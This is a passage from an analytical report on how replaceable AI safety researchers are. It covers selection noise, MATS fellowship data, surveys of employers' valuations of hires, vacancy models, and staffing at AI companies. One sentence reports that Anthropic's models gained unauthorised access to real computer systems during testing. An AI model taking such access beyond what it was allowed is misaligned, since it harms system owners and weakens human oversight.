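The calculations above assume that the employer knows who is best. Suppose instead that its assessments have a correlation of 0.5 with true performance, and that both follow a normal distribution. With 100 applicants, the top scorer will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean score and the runner-up about 2.15. Their expected true performance is only half as far above the mean, at 1.25 and 1.07 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.36 in scores corresponds to an expected gap of 0.18 in performance.

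A high score comes partly from ability and partly from luck, such as a familiar question in the interview. People at the top of a ranking have usually had more than their share of luck, which won't help them do the job. The runner-up has usually been lucky too, but slightly less so, and the gap in ability between the two is therefore likely to be smaller than the gap in their scores.

Each person's performance will also vary widely around the prediction, so in this example the first choice is better than the runner-up only about 56% of the time. The assessment therefore helps little in choosing between the two top-scoring applicants. It is still well worth doing, because someone 1.25 standard deviations above the average is far better than an applicant picked at random.

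Long tails make little difference to this result. In the log-normal row of the table, the same error would raise the runner-up's expected share from 66% to about 83% with 100 applicants. 80,000 Hours tried a similar error in its spreadsheet, typically multiplying each person's true productivity by something between 0.4 and 2.2, and found that the gaps shrank. Employers who feel that losing their first choice is a serious loss may be right, but they may also be judging by the measured gap, which tends to overstate the true one.

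The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* emphasises that the accuracy of each selection method varies considerably between settings. If an employer read a senior applicant's past papers and talked to her collaborators, and its judgement had a correlation of 0.8 with her later performance, the expected true gap would be 0.29. For someone straight out of university, the correlation may be closer to 0.3, which would give an expected true gap of 0.11.

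### How well do people in AI safety judge newcomers?

In early 2023, Lawrence Chan, then at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, argued in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* that newcomers take rejection too seriously. He wrote the post in about four hours and based it mostly on experience and argument. OpenAI had twice turned him down for an internship without an interview. Beth Barnes, who ran the center's evaluations project, told him that an AI lab had declined to extend her post and offered her a very junior job as an operations assistant instead. These stories come from people who eventually did well, so they show that evaluators make bad mistakes, but not how often.

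Chan's post also includes ratings from an unnamed senior researcher, who listed 60people they had met before 2021, when all were juniors who already cared about AI safety. The researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed at the time and rated how promising each seemed now. On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05, so the early impressions were about right overall. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is large given that most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people with the highest ratings now had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

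The change in ratings implies a rough correlation between the early and later ones. If the ratings at both dates had a standard deviation of 1.37, a correlation of 0.5 would produce exactly that much change. A range of 5 to 8 suggests a narrower spread, and therefore a lower correlation. The estimate is shaky because the researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory, knowing how people had turned out, which probably makes the first impressions look more accurate than they were. Some of the change must also be real improvement rather than misjudgement. But an employer hiring a junior is trying to predict how good they will become, so failing to foresee improvement is also an error in selection.

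Barnes made a similar point about her own hiring. She wanted to know how fast people would grow, which is harder to judge than what they can already do. Even long work trials left her unsure, because people's results seemed to depend heavily on things like whether they worked from the office and how much attention she gave them.

### The MATS selection data

An analysis presented as coming from MATS (2026) gives more figures, but its origin is uncertain. It has no named author, is dated 10 May 2026, and is hosted on a general web-hosting service. MATS is not known to have announced it. It spells out the fellowship's name as "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security", which is not the usual version, and a remark that something has been "Saved to project memory" suggests that an AI coding tool wrote at least part of it. The analysis is probably genuine, because it contains so much detail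 about individual cohorts, but the figures are unconfirmed and no estimate should depend on them alone.

According to the overview, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. It also says that application data explained at most about 25% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows in earlier cohorts. The detailed page, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, gives 8%, 34% and 26% for three successive cohorts. The last two exceed the overview's maximum. Each calculation used only 55 to 67 fellows. If the model used half a dozen facts about each applicant, they would appear to explain about a tenth of the variation by chance alone.

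Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise in the ratings. In *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings*, Shen, Cucina and colleagues (2014) defend 0.52 as the best estimate of the reliability of job performance ratings. At that level, even someone who knew every worker's true performance could explain only about half the variation in their ratings. If mentors are no better at rating than other supervisors, 25% is about half of the most that any selection method could explain.

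Another page, *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, looks at a commercial coding test that applicants took. In three cohorts, a randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time. Among those who got in, however, test scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). The page calls this a robust finding and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

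Mentors rated only people whom MATS had already admitted, so their ratings can understate how well a selection score predicts performance among all applicants. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all 2,200 applicants, and the programme takes the 120 with the highest scores. Those 120 have very similar scores, so the differences between them predict little. Among them the correlation falls to about 0.21, and the score explains less than 5% of the variation in performance, compared with 25% among all applicants.

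MATS didn't admit people on the coding test alone, which adds another distortion. Someone admitted despite a poor coding score must have impressed the reviewers in some other way. If coding and research skill matter equally, and a programme admits people on the total of the two, then among those who only just got in, the best coders will be the worst researchers. Coding scores in that group could then be unrelated to performance, even though coding skill helps everyone.

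The overview's figures show that a score distinguishes applicants less well once earlier stages have narrowed the pool. In the summer 2026 round, a composite score ranked an applicant whom at least one research group wanted above one whom no group wanted 82% of the time in the whole pool, but only 68% of the time among those who reached the last stage. To find out how useful the coding test is, MATS would have to admit a few people regardless of their scores and see how they did.

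The narrow pool of candidates who passed the earlier stages is partly the right one for judging replaceability, because it includes both the first choice and the runner-up. If scores barely distinguish between candidates at that point, an employer's preference for one over the other is weak evidence of which will do better. That doesn't mean the two are equally good, or that one of the lowest-ranked applicants would have done just as well.

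### What the leading employers leave behind

The quality of a runner-up also depends on who has been hiring before. Board, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Sadzik, in *Recruiting Talent*, model a market in which workers are either talented or not, and all of them apply to the best-paying employer first. Each employer gives applicants a test that talented people always pass and that catches untalented ones with probability p. People who fail simply apply to the next employer, which doesn't know that they have failed. If a share q of the applicants is talented, the share among those hired is

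q / [1 − (1−q)p]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 out of 1,000 applicants are talented and that every employer's test rejects 80% of the others. The best-paying employers hire 100 people, about 56 of them talented, which lowers the talented share of the remaining applicants from 20% to 16%. With an equally good test, the next employers hire 100 people and get about 49 talented ones, and the group after that gets about 40. Interviewed for UCLA Anderson Review's *Google Says to Hire the Best, but Suppose You Can't?*, Board compared the later employers to someone fishing downstream from a very good fisherman.

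In Board and colleagues' model, when talent is scarce, the employers that are best at judging people pay the most and choose first. This is the worst possible order for the industry as a whole. A larger number of talented people would get jobs if the employers that judge poorly chose first, because their hiring would barely change the share of talented people left in the pool. The industry also does better with one test whose results every employer can see than with equally accurate private tests at each employer, because with a shared test a bad candidate can't keep applying until some employer makes a mistake.

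If AI companies pay the most, nonprofits and universities would be hiring from the people those companies turned down. This effect is probably weaker in AI safety than in the model, which assumes workers care only about pay. Some safety researchers accept a lower salary for work they believe in, and in a field of roughly a thousand people, employers can often find out who has turned whom down. Real hiring tests also reject some talented people, who then become available to the next employer.

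In the model, two applicants who pass the same employer's test are equally likely to be talented, so the employer should expect no difference between the first choice and the runner-up when it hires. A gap appears only after someone has worked long enough to show that she is talented. If one of the best-paying employers in the example then had to replace her from the same pool, it would have a 56% chance of getting another talented person, while an employer in the third group would have a 40% chance. A junior hire is like the new applicant, and an established senior researcher is like the employee who has shown her talent. The senior researcher is hardest to replace at the employers that pay least.

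## What do employers say a hire is worth in money?

Most published employer estimates of what a hire is worth in money come from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and that funds and staffs much AI safety work. Leaders of its organisations meet every year, and the organisers often survey them there. According to the EA Forum's entry *Leaders Forum*, the event began in 2016, has changed its name twice and is now called the Meta Coordination Forum.

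80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) asked leaders how much money would have made up for a typical recent hire being unavailable to anyone for a further three years. The 2018 survey changed the question slightly, asking how large a payment, received today, would fully make up for a typical recent hire doing no work, for the respondent's organisation or any other, over the next three years. Each survey had just under 40 respondents, of whom 23 to 27 put a price on a hire.

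The median employer valued a junior hire at $250,000 in 2017 and $450,000 in 2018, and a senior hire at $1 million and then $3 million. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) calls the two years' answers very similar, although the senior median had tripled. Individual answers varied widely. In 2018, a tenth of respondents valued a senior hire at $380,000 or less, and a third at $10 million or more. In 2017, leaving out a single answer cut the average for a senior hire from $7.6 million to $3.6 million.

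The 2018 respondents included one person each from OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. But 80,000 Hours promised anonymity and published only combined results, so readers can't tell what the AI safety organisations said. The job titles also don't fit AI safety research well. Typical junior hires were research assistants, event organisers, administrators and web developers, while typical senior hires were chief executives and directors of research or operations.

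One survey question in 2018 was specifically about AI safety researchers. Respondents estimated how much Open Philanthropy, a large funder, should pay for the immediate arrival of someone able to get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, and the middle 80% ran from $350,000 to $8.2 million. This is a good question for a funder because the newcomer gives up no other safety work and anyone she displaces is still available. But the answers are hard to interpret because, as 80,000 Hours pointed out, some respondents may have thought the money would come out of that year's grants, and others that it would come out of global health spending thirty years later.

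### Putting a price on the runner-up

The questions about losing a recent hire include no mention of a replacement. Some respondents may have assumed the job would stay vacant for three years, and others that it would be filled after a few months. Only the second group would have taken replaceability into account.

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, published in January 2025, asked its 25 respondents to imagine a typical hiring round at their own organisation and say how much money would make them indifferent between hiring their first choice and their second.

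| What the money makes up for | Junior, median | Junior, average | Senior, median | Senior, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent hire unavailable for three years (2017) | $250,000 | $1.2m | $1.0m | $7.6m |
| Recent hire stops work for three years (2018) | $450,000 | $1.05m | $3.0m | $7.4m |
| Runner-up instead of first choice (2024) | $50,000 | $88,737 | $225,000 | $455,278 |

The 2024 question comes closer to measuring replaceability because it asked respondents to estimate v − w, the difference between what the two candidates would produce in the job. But the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 post event summary* describes the 39 attendees as leaders of community-building organisations and projects, so they were not typical employers of AI safety researchers. Rethink Priorities also sent a shorter survey to other organisations, but only seven replied. The forum met again in 2025, but Rethink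 Priorities doesn't seem to have published newer figures.

Rethink Priorities also asked how much money would make up for leaving the post empty. The average answer was $272,222 for a junior post and $1.45 million for a senior one. Judging by the averages, the first choice's lead over the runner-up is worth about a third as much as filling the post. The median respondent put it at about a fifth for juniors and a quarter for seniors. So the runner-up would provide between two thirds and four fifths of the value, which is close to what the exponential and Pareto distributions gave for a pool of 100 applicants.

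These answers suggest that senior hires are only slightly less replaceable than junior ones, as a proportion of their value. But employers value senior hires about five times as highly, so a similar proportional lead over the next-best candidate is worth about five times as much money.

The gap in output may be smaller, because an employer that leaves a post empty saves a salary and a manager's time. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) illustrates this with invented numbers. One hire produces $150,000 a year, another produces $110,000, and each takes up $100,000 of management time. The first produces 36% more than the second but is worth five times as much after costs. If the 2024 respondents had subtracted, say, $200,000 in costs from the value of a junior hire, the average first choice would produce about $472,000 and the runner-up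 $383,000, or 81% as much.

The question can be read as asking for a hire's value either before or after subtracting these costs. Rethink Priorities seems to have assumed that respondents had not subtracted them. It noted that the median value of a junior runner-up, $95,000, was close to what an employee costs, and suggested that hiring the runner-up might often not be worthwhile. But if respondents had subtracted the costs, the $95,000 is what the employer gains after covering them, so hiring the runner-up would be worthwhile.

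We can put both sets of 2024 answers into the formula for added value. If there is a 30% chance that the post stays empty, as in the original example, an employer loses about $144,000 on average when its first choice for a junior post declines (0.7 × $88,737 + 0.3 × $272,222). For a senior post, it loses about $754,000. These figures leave out what either candidate would do elsewhere.

In a comment on 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience they most need* (2018), a commenter known as AGB showed how much a hire's value can depend on what the runner-up does instead. Suppose candidate A would be worth $500,000 a year to an organisation after all costs, and candidate B $400,000. The organisation should pay no more than $100,000 a year to have A in its applicant pool. But if B then does equally valuable work elsewhere, A's arrival is worth $500,000 a year to the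 world. AGB had once found it plausible that B would do so, but by October 2018 he thought B would more likely than not spend a long time unemployed or stay in an ordinary job. If B has an even chance of finding equally valuable work and otherwise does nothing useful, A's arrival is worth $300,000 a year to the world.

The same issue came up with another 2024 answer. On average, respondents put the value of someone like their typical junior hire joining the effective altruism community at about $2 million, and someone like their typical senior hire at $7.3 million. A commenter objected that people would need implausibly long careers to be worth that much. Going by the averages, a junior would have to be some employer's first choice 23 times, and a senior 16 times. Rethink Priorities replied that it had compared the value of a new member with the value of filling a post, and that the typical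 ratio was only about five. Its comparison is right if newcomers mostly fill posts that would have stayed empty, or free other people for equally useful work. If they mostly displace people who then leave the field, the commenter's comparison is better.

### Why didn't they hire faster?

The organisations hired only about 30 to 50 people in the year before October 2018 and turned away applicants who looked qualified, although they should have been hiring as fast as they could if a junior hire was worth $450,000 and a senior one $3 million. A leader at Rethink Priorities commented on the 80,000 Hours survey that he had no trouble finding junior staff and was even rejecting strong senior applicants. He felt short of money and management capacity, and would not have given up hundreds of thousands of dollars for a good hire. Applicants were still puzzled years later. *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*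 (2025) describes its author's applications for about 25 jobs in half a year, each of which attracted hundreds of candidates and one more than 1,200.

80,000 Hours, in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018), replied that the survey had asked about people who had already proved themselves. Their employer has already found, tested and trained them and knows they are good, which isn't true of the next recruit. Suppose a junior hire who works out is worth $450,000, half of new hires are worth nothing, and finding and training each new hire takes $200,000 of senior staff time. A new hire is then worth only $25,000 on average after subtracting that cost. So an employer could sensibly refuse $400,000 to give up a proven employee and still be in no hurry to recruit another.

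This explanation is the most convincing, but it means the headline figures are a poor guide to the value of a new applicant. A commenter made this point, and the person who wrote the survey question agreed that the wording had probably been a mistake. He estimated that an employer has paid about half the costs of hiring by the time it makes an offer, so the figures would be somewhat too high even for someone who already had an offer.

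80,000 Hours also argued that a small organisation can take on only so many people a year without overloading its managers. This limit explains why such organisations reject good applicants, but it also makes the high valuations harder to accept. An organisation that turns away people it would gladly hire can replace a departing junior with one of them, so it loses the difference in value between the two plus the cost of training the replacement.

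The risk of a bad hire is another reason for caution, since one disgruntled employee can undo the work of several good ones. This risk matters most when an employer can't judge applicants well, but such an employer also can't be very sure that its first choice is better than the runner-up.

Employers could also have offered higher pay. One respondent in the 2017 survey guessed that raising salaries by 50% would bring in about 10% more hires and, because existing staff would need the same raise, increase total costs by about 30%. For an organisation with a budget of $3 million that hires five people a year, that would mean another $900,000 a year for one more hire every two years. An employer could therefore value a senior hire at $1 million and still reasonably decide not to raise salaries, even if existing staff became slightly more productive, as the respondent expected. Other respondents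 said that suitable people didn't exist at any salary.

Some organisations may have named large sums because extra money was of little use to them, in which case the figures are not evidence that staff were valuable. This could explain part of the 2018 results, since respondents rated their lack of funding at 1.5 out of 4 and their lack of talent at 2.8. It is less plausible for 2024. Organisations at that year's forum said they could together use another $86 million over the following year before their spending became half as cost-effective, so a few hundred thousand dollars would have been useful to them.

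The answers may also have been careless. 80,000 Hours thought it likely that mistakes had inflated the figures, and that most people had given a gut reaction after a couple of minutes. Losing a colleague is much easier to picture than how the organisation would adapt or what else her manager would do with the time. Other mistakes would lower the figures, such as forgetting that a junior hire may later become a manager. In 2024 respondents had half an hour for a long survey, and two commented that they had felt rushed. Answers were high in both 2017 and 2018, but that is weak evidence that they were accurate, because the 2018 respondents may have read the earlier results.

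Another commenter under the 80,000 Hours post suggested that junior and senior hiring work differently, which would partly explain the puzzle. On this account, organisations wanted every senior person who met a very high standard and needed little management, while junior jobs had more talented candidates than places, whatever the employers did. In this report's terms, employers hired senior people to a roughly fixed standard and filled a roughly fixed number of junior posts. More recently, one employer said there were tens or hundreds of people they would be keen to hire as researchers, but that people who could develop a research strategy on their own were much harder to find.

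### What recruiters can and can't see

Recruiters disagree about how far ahead the first choice usually is. One with more than six years' experience at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a community-building charity, couldn't remember a time when the top two candidates were indistinguishable. The first choice often seemed much better, perhaps with twice the expected impact, and the charity had sometimes left a post empty because nobody else was good enough. An operations recruiter at Rethink Priorities often had several good candidates for junior roles and chose between them almost arbitrarily. He suspected that the Centre paid more attention to whether applicants shared its values and culture. If so, fewer of its applicants would meet all the requirements, and the second-best would tend to be further behind.

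In one tally of about 20 operations jobs, roughly 15 had a runner-up worth hiring. The more senior jobs had suitable alternatives and some of the junior ones did not, although the recruiter thought alternatives were usually harder to find for senior jobs. None of this testimony is about hiring AI safety researchers.

The main objection to such testimony is that no employer deliberately hires its second choice, so recruiters never find out whether they ranked the two candidates correctly. If the first choice does well, that seems to confirm the decision, even though the runner-up might have done just as well. Respondents to the 2024 survey had the same problem, because they could think of actual colleagues when picturing a first choice but had to imagine the runner-up's work.

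Employers can see how a runner-up performs when the first choice declines the offer. Comparing these hires with first choices in similar jobs would give a rough measure of the gap between the two groups. The measure might be biased, because candidates with the best alternatives are the most likely to decline, and their runners-up may come from unusually strong pools. Rejected finalists who take similar jobs elsewhere could provide more evidence. *More sharing of top candidates*, a memo written for the 2025 forum, proposes that employers recommend such finalists to one another. If employers also tracked how those finalists performed, they could begin to check their rankings.

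## Do vacancies in AI safety get filled, and by whom?

When the first choice turns down a job, an employer with a fixed number of posts offers it to the runner-up. An employer that hires everyone who meets a fixed standard makes no extra offer, because whether the runner-up gets one depends only on whether they meet the standard.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant would produce 10 units of research value in a job and the runner-up would produce 9. If she declined an offer from a nonprofit with one post, it would hire the runner-up and lose 1 unit, so she is 90% replaceable there. A second nonprofit hires everyone who would produce at least 8 units, so it makes an offer to both. If she declines, it loses all 10 of her units, because it would have hired the runner-up anyway. If her salary and her supervisor's time produce 2 units elsewhere, the net loss is 8. She is therefore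 worth eight times as much to the second nonprofit as to the first, leaving aside what she and the runner-up would do in other jobs.

In the formula for added value, q is the chance of an empty post. It is zero if the number of posts is fixed and one if the standard is fixed. In the original worked example, the first choice adds 2 with a fixed number of posts and 4 with a fixed standard. The gap would be larger if the displaced runner-up did no useful work elsewhere.

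Most employers probably combine the two rules. They have a limited number of posts, but they would rather leave one empty than hire someone below a certain standard. What happens after a refusal then depends on how many other applicants meet the standard. If λ is the average number who do, and applicants vary independently of one another, the chance that there is nobody else is roughly

q = e^(−λ)

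The post stays empty about 14% of the time if there are two other suitable applicants on average, and about 61% of the time if there are 0.5. The total number of applicants doesn't predict q well, because a job with 1,000 applicants may have no more suitable ones than a job with 100.

An outsider could tell the rules apart by looking at whom employers hire when an unusually strong group applies. An employer with a fixed number of posts hires better people, while one with a fixed standard hires more people. The most direct evidence would be what employers did after a candidate turned down an offer. If they usually made another offer within a week or two, the number of posts was close to fixed, but if they usually advertised again or gave up, too few applicants met their standard.

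### Applicants and empty posts

There appear to be no public data on how long AI safety vacancies last. No one seems to have published a full account of a hiring round for a technical safety researcher either, with the number of applicants, the number who were good enough and the result.

The applicant counts from 2025 and 2026 are mostly for work other than research. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for one special projects job. The closest figure for research is an unconfirmed count of about 18 applicants per offer for the summer 2026 MATS fellowship, but those offers were for training places.

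Such counts exaggerate the competition. Recruiters complain of AI-written applications and of applicants who could not discuss the experience on their own CVs. But even if nine in ten of the 670 were worthless, 67 would remain. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who seemed good enough to advance to the next stage. If a tenth of those would have met the final standard, an average round would have two qualified candidates, which puts q at about 14%.

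Experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety describe posts that stay open for months and employers who say they would rather leave a post empty than make a bad hire. This suggests that employers hold to a fixed standard, though slow procedures can also keep a post empty. One senior candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months. A process that long keeps the post open for eight months even if several suitable people apply in the first week.

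For technical jobs, the best evidence is still the interviews that MATS held in late 2025. Because supervisors were scarce, employers relied heavily on having worked with a candidate themselves or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. MATS calls this "hyper-selective hiring". But an employer that hires one applicant out of 200 may have found only one who was good enough or may have had only one post, so selectivity alone doesn't show which of the two limits hiring.

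A shortage of supervisors probably limits junior hiring more than senior hiring. If a senior researcher has time to guide three juniors and one declines, the next good junior can take the place, so the number of junior posts stays roughly fixed. A senior recruit doesn't take up a supervisor's time and may supervise others, so an employer with enough money has reason to hire every suitable one it finds. This inference fits what employers told MATS, but no count of declined offers or unfilled posts confirms it.

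To measure q, employers would have to publish four things about each post:

- the date they began looking and the date somebody accepted
- whether they advertised the post more than once
- the number of applicants per hire, by type of role and seniority, and how many of the applicants were good enough
- the reason for any failed search, such as weak candidates, refused offers, lost funding or a change of plan

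Counting the adverts on a job board would overstate the share of jobs that are hard to fill, because those adverts stay up longer. If employers opened equal numbers of junior and senior jobs, and filled the junior ones in two months and the senior ones in nine, about 82% of the jobs open on a typical day would be senior.

### Hiring inside AI companies

Safety teams at AI companies may not be able to hire everyone they want, even though the companies have far more money than nonprofits. MATS heard that internal headcount rules kept some larger, well-established organisations from growing, although they clearly had room for more people. It did not name the organisations. A team under such a limit has a fixed number of posts regardless of its hiring standard, so if a candidate declines an offer, the runner-up gets the job. Someone who persuaded management to raise the limit might add more than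 another excellent applicant would.

Job adverts don't show which rule a company follows. In *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the company sought people at several levels of seniority to help prevent misuse of its models. It asked for a strong background in machine learning but not for safety experience, and didn't give the number of posts. A company with a fixed standard would write an advert like that, but so would one with an unpublished headcount limit. The OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, reports that Anthropic was recruiting 32 safety and security specialists. That may just be the number of jobs on its website at the time.

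Junior applicants may be competing for a smaller share of the posts. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the company's hiring than before, and that hiring managers increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation. This is Anthropic's research on itself, and it covers the whole company, not just the safety teams. The number of junior posts could still have risen if total hiring grew.

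Companies fill many safety jobs without opening them to outside candidates. They tend to give implementation roles to their own engineers, who, according to MATS, already know the company's systems and standards. Outsiders can't learn this work elsewhere. So if an outsider turns down such a job, an employee can probably do it about as well, and AI safety loses little if that employee was doing ordinary product work before.

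A company can also reassign many employees at once. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026, after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the company said it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during an earlier push.

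Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic later moved more staff. By the end of November 2026, it had already shifted dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. For comparison, the 2025 tally counted about 600 technical safety researchers in the whole field.

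Many of the people Anthropic moved will fix security holes rather than do safety research, such as studying whether a model deceives its users, and the first 150 moved only temporarily. But an experienced engineer can quickly learn to run experiments that someone else has designed, which makes a junior applicant from outside easier to replace. Engineers new to safety also need someone to tell them which experiments are worth running, so a senior safety researcher may become more valuable when a company moves a hundred engineers into her area.

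These moves also make it harder to estimate what an outside hire adds. If the company would otherwise have moved one of its own engineers into the job, hiring the outsider mainly keeps that engineer on product work. For AI safety, that is worth about nothing, or less than nothing if faster AI development does net harm.

### OpenAI's search for a head of preparedness

The best-documented recent search for a senior person in AI safety was for a manager, OpenAI's head of preparedness. The preparedness team assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced the search on 27 December 2025. The job paid $555,000 a year plus equity, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*.

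Altman named Dylan Scandinaro on 3 February 2026, Tang (2026) reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*. That was 38 days after Altman's post, but OpenAI may have started looking before the post, and Scandinaro may have accepted before he was named.

The previous head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down around late March 2025, according to an article from the newsletter Obsolete on the EA Forum. A spokesperson said at the time that several teams now shared the work. These dates imply that OpenAI had no head of preparedness for a little over ten months. The gap is poor evidence of a shortage of candidates, because the company seems to have decided to do without the post, changed its mind, and then found someone within weeks. The high salary and the publicity probably helped it hire quickly.

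Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role", as Mint reported in *Things to move fast*. This is weak evidence that the runner-up was far behind, because chief executives tend to praise people when they announce their appointment, and Altman had no reason to mention a second choice who was nearly as good.

The appointment took someone from another safety team, so filling OpenAI's vacancy may have opened one at Anthropic. Scandinaro had worked at Anthropic since May 2025, and Tang describes him as previously listed on an AI safety team there. Neither company seems to have disclosed whether Anthropic replaced him. If it quickly found someone about as good, AI safety gained most of the value of Scandinaro's work at OpenAI. If not, Anthropic's loss offset part of that gain.

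*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reported that Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on self-improving AI systems. If the Financial Times was right, he led the team for just under six of the sixteen months after Candela stepped down.

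OpenAI has redesigned safety posts before. In 2023 it gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and instead created three teams, including the preparedness team (techyes, *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups*, 2023). This is a rare public report of a failed search in this area, though the job was not in research. In July 2026 the company planned to replace its departing head of safety with an executive in charge of both research and safety (Chen, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, 2026). A month later, it again described someone as its head of safety.

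When a senior person leaves or declines an offer, the employer may divide the work among staff who already have other duties, instead of hiring the runner-up or leaving it undone. The loss is then whatever they do less well than that person would have, plus whatever they neglect to make time for it. The chance that the company will reorganise the job within a year also matters to anyone considering it.

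### Would a less careful person take the job?

Some people think that anyone worried about AI should accept a safety job at an AI company, because whoever took it instead would be less careful. A commenter on Ellen (2024), *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, made this argument about AGI labs, which are companies that aim to build AI with general, human-level abilities. The commenter said the replacement would on average be less skilled and less motivated by safety, while the company could still use its safety work for publicity almost as effectively. The commenter added that colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so a persuasive employee who takes the dangers seriously can make the whole organisation more cautious.

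The argument works only if someone else would take the job. Suppose the work makes AI somewhat safer but also does some harm by speeding up AI or making the company look more responsible than it is. The numbers are invented.

| What happens | Good | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the job | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| A less careful person takes it and does the same harm | 5 | 12 | −7 |
| A less careful person takes it and does less harm | 5 | 8 | −3 |
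| The post stays empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the less careful person would do the same harm, her taking the job improves matters by 5. If the post would otherwise stay empty, her taking it makes matters worse by 2. She can't count all of the good and also ignore the harm, because that would mean assuming both that nobody else could do the job and that somebody else would.

The third row matters because a better researcher may also do more harm. Ellen argued that safety techniques help companies build and sell more useful systems. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both easier to control and a better product. He also thought that research on dangerous capabilities could give other people ideas for building them, and that managers under competitive pressure could move safety staff to other work. In the table, if the replacement would do 8 units of harm instead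 of 12, hiring the better researcher improves matters by only 1 unit. If the replacement would do less than 7, it would be better to hire him.

The harm from lending a company credibility probably depends more on who is hired than the other harms do. Ellen wrote that a company can use its safety work to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers. A respected researcher helps with all of this more than an unknown one, and Ellen would rather see companies hire "less talented sketchy-looking people". One answer is that a company with a hundred safety staff gains little credibility from one more, while the extra research may be just as useful as before. This answer is less convincing if the new hire is famous in the field.

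Having safety staff doesn't guarantee a good reputation either. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) writes that Anthropic, founded on the fear that AI could end humanity, is losing allies who helped build it. But those allies know the field well, and politicians and customers may be easier to impress.

An 80,000 Hours staff member replied to Ellen that the charity disagreed with him, and that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers. Supporters also point out that the companies have the most advanced models to study, and that a safety researcher probably speeds up AI less than most of the company's other employees do. An employee could also warn the public about a serious danger. Ellen answered that he didn't yet know of any researcher who had blown the whistle on their own company, but the commenter thought that there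 had been nothing dangerous enough to report.

Ellen also objected to treating the choice as an individual one. He thought that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community might see the need to restrict the companies' work. Comparing what happens with and without one applicant misses this possibility, as it did with the twenty people who each waited for the others. But many people would have to refuse together to leave the posts empty. Anthropic has shown that it can move more than a hundred of its own staff into safety and security work, and many of them may never have considered themselves part of that community.

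A replacement in an implementation job could plausibly be less careful, since companies fill these jobs with engineers who may have no safety background. But someone carrying out a set design has little room to be careful or careless about the larger risks. Carefulness matters most in senior staff who help decide what the company tests or releases. When OpenAI filled a job of that kind, it chose someone from a rival's safety team, and nobody outside the company knows who its second choice was.

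## How fast do training programmes supply new researchers, and would those people have come anyway?

Most people who could replace a junior AI safety researcher come from fellowships. A spring 2026 review of the field's hiring needs projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year, about twice as many as the field employed in 2025. Many of the fellowships admitted fewer than 3% of applicants. The reviewer had not yet published the data behind these figures, and the total probably counts people twice if they did two fellowships that year. It may also include part-time remote programmes such as SPAR, which accepted about 300 people in one round, roughly three times as many as MATS.

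MATS admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure includes people who gave up partway through, and about 7% of those who completed every stage got in. For summer 2026, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of MATS's unsigned analysis of its selection data, reports 126 offers for 2,203 applications, or 5.7%. It isn't clear which of the two 2025 rates is comparable. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, also from MATS, shows completed applications rising from 1,184 to 2,210 over five cohorts, with two dips.

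A lower admission rate doesn't prove that the fellows are getting better. One critic, who runs a nonprofit in the field, thought the typical MATS fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half the fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human existence. MATS disputed this and said mentors' ratings and other measures of technical ability had risen consistently. But in the unsigned analysis, mentors' average ratings were between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four successive cohorts, which looks flat. Ratings can't settle the dispute anyway, because the critic cared about whether fellows understood the risks, and many mentors mainly want people who can run experiments.

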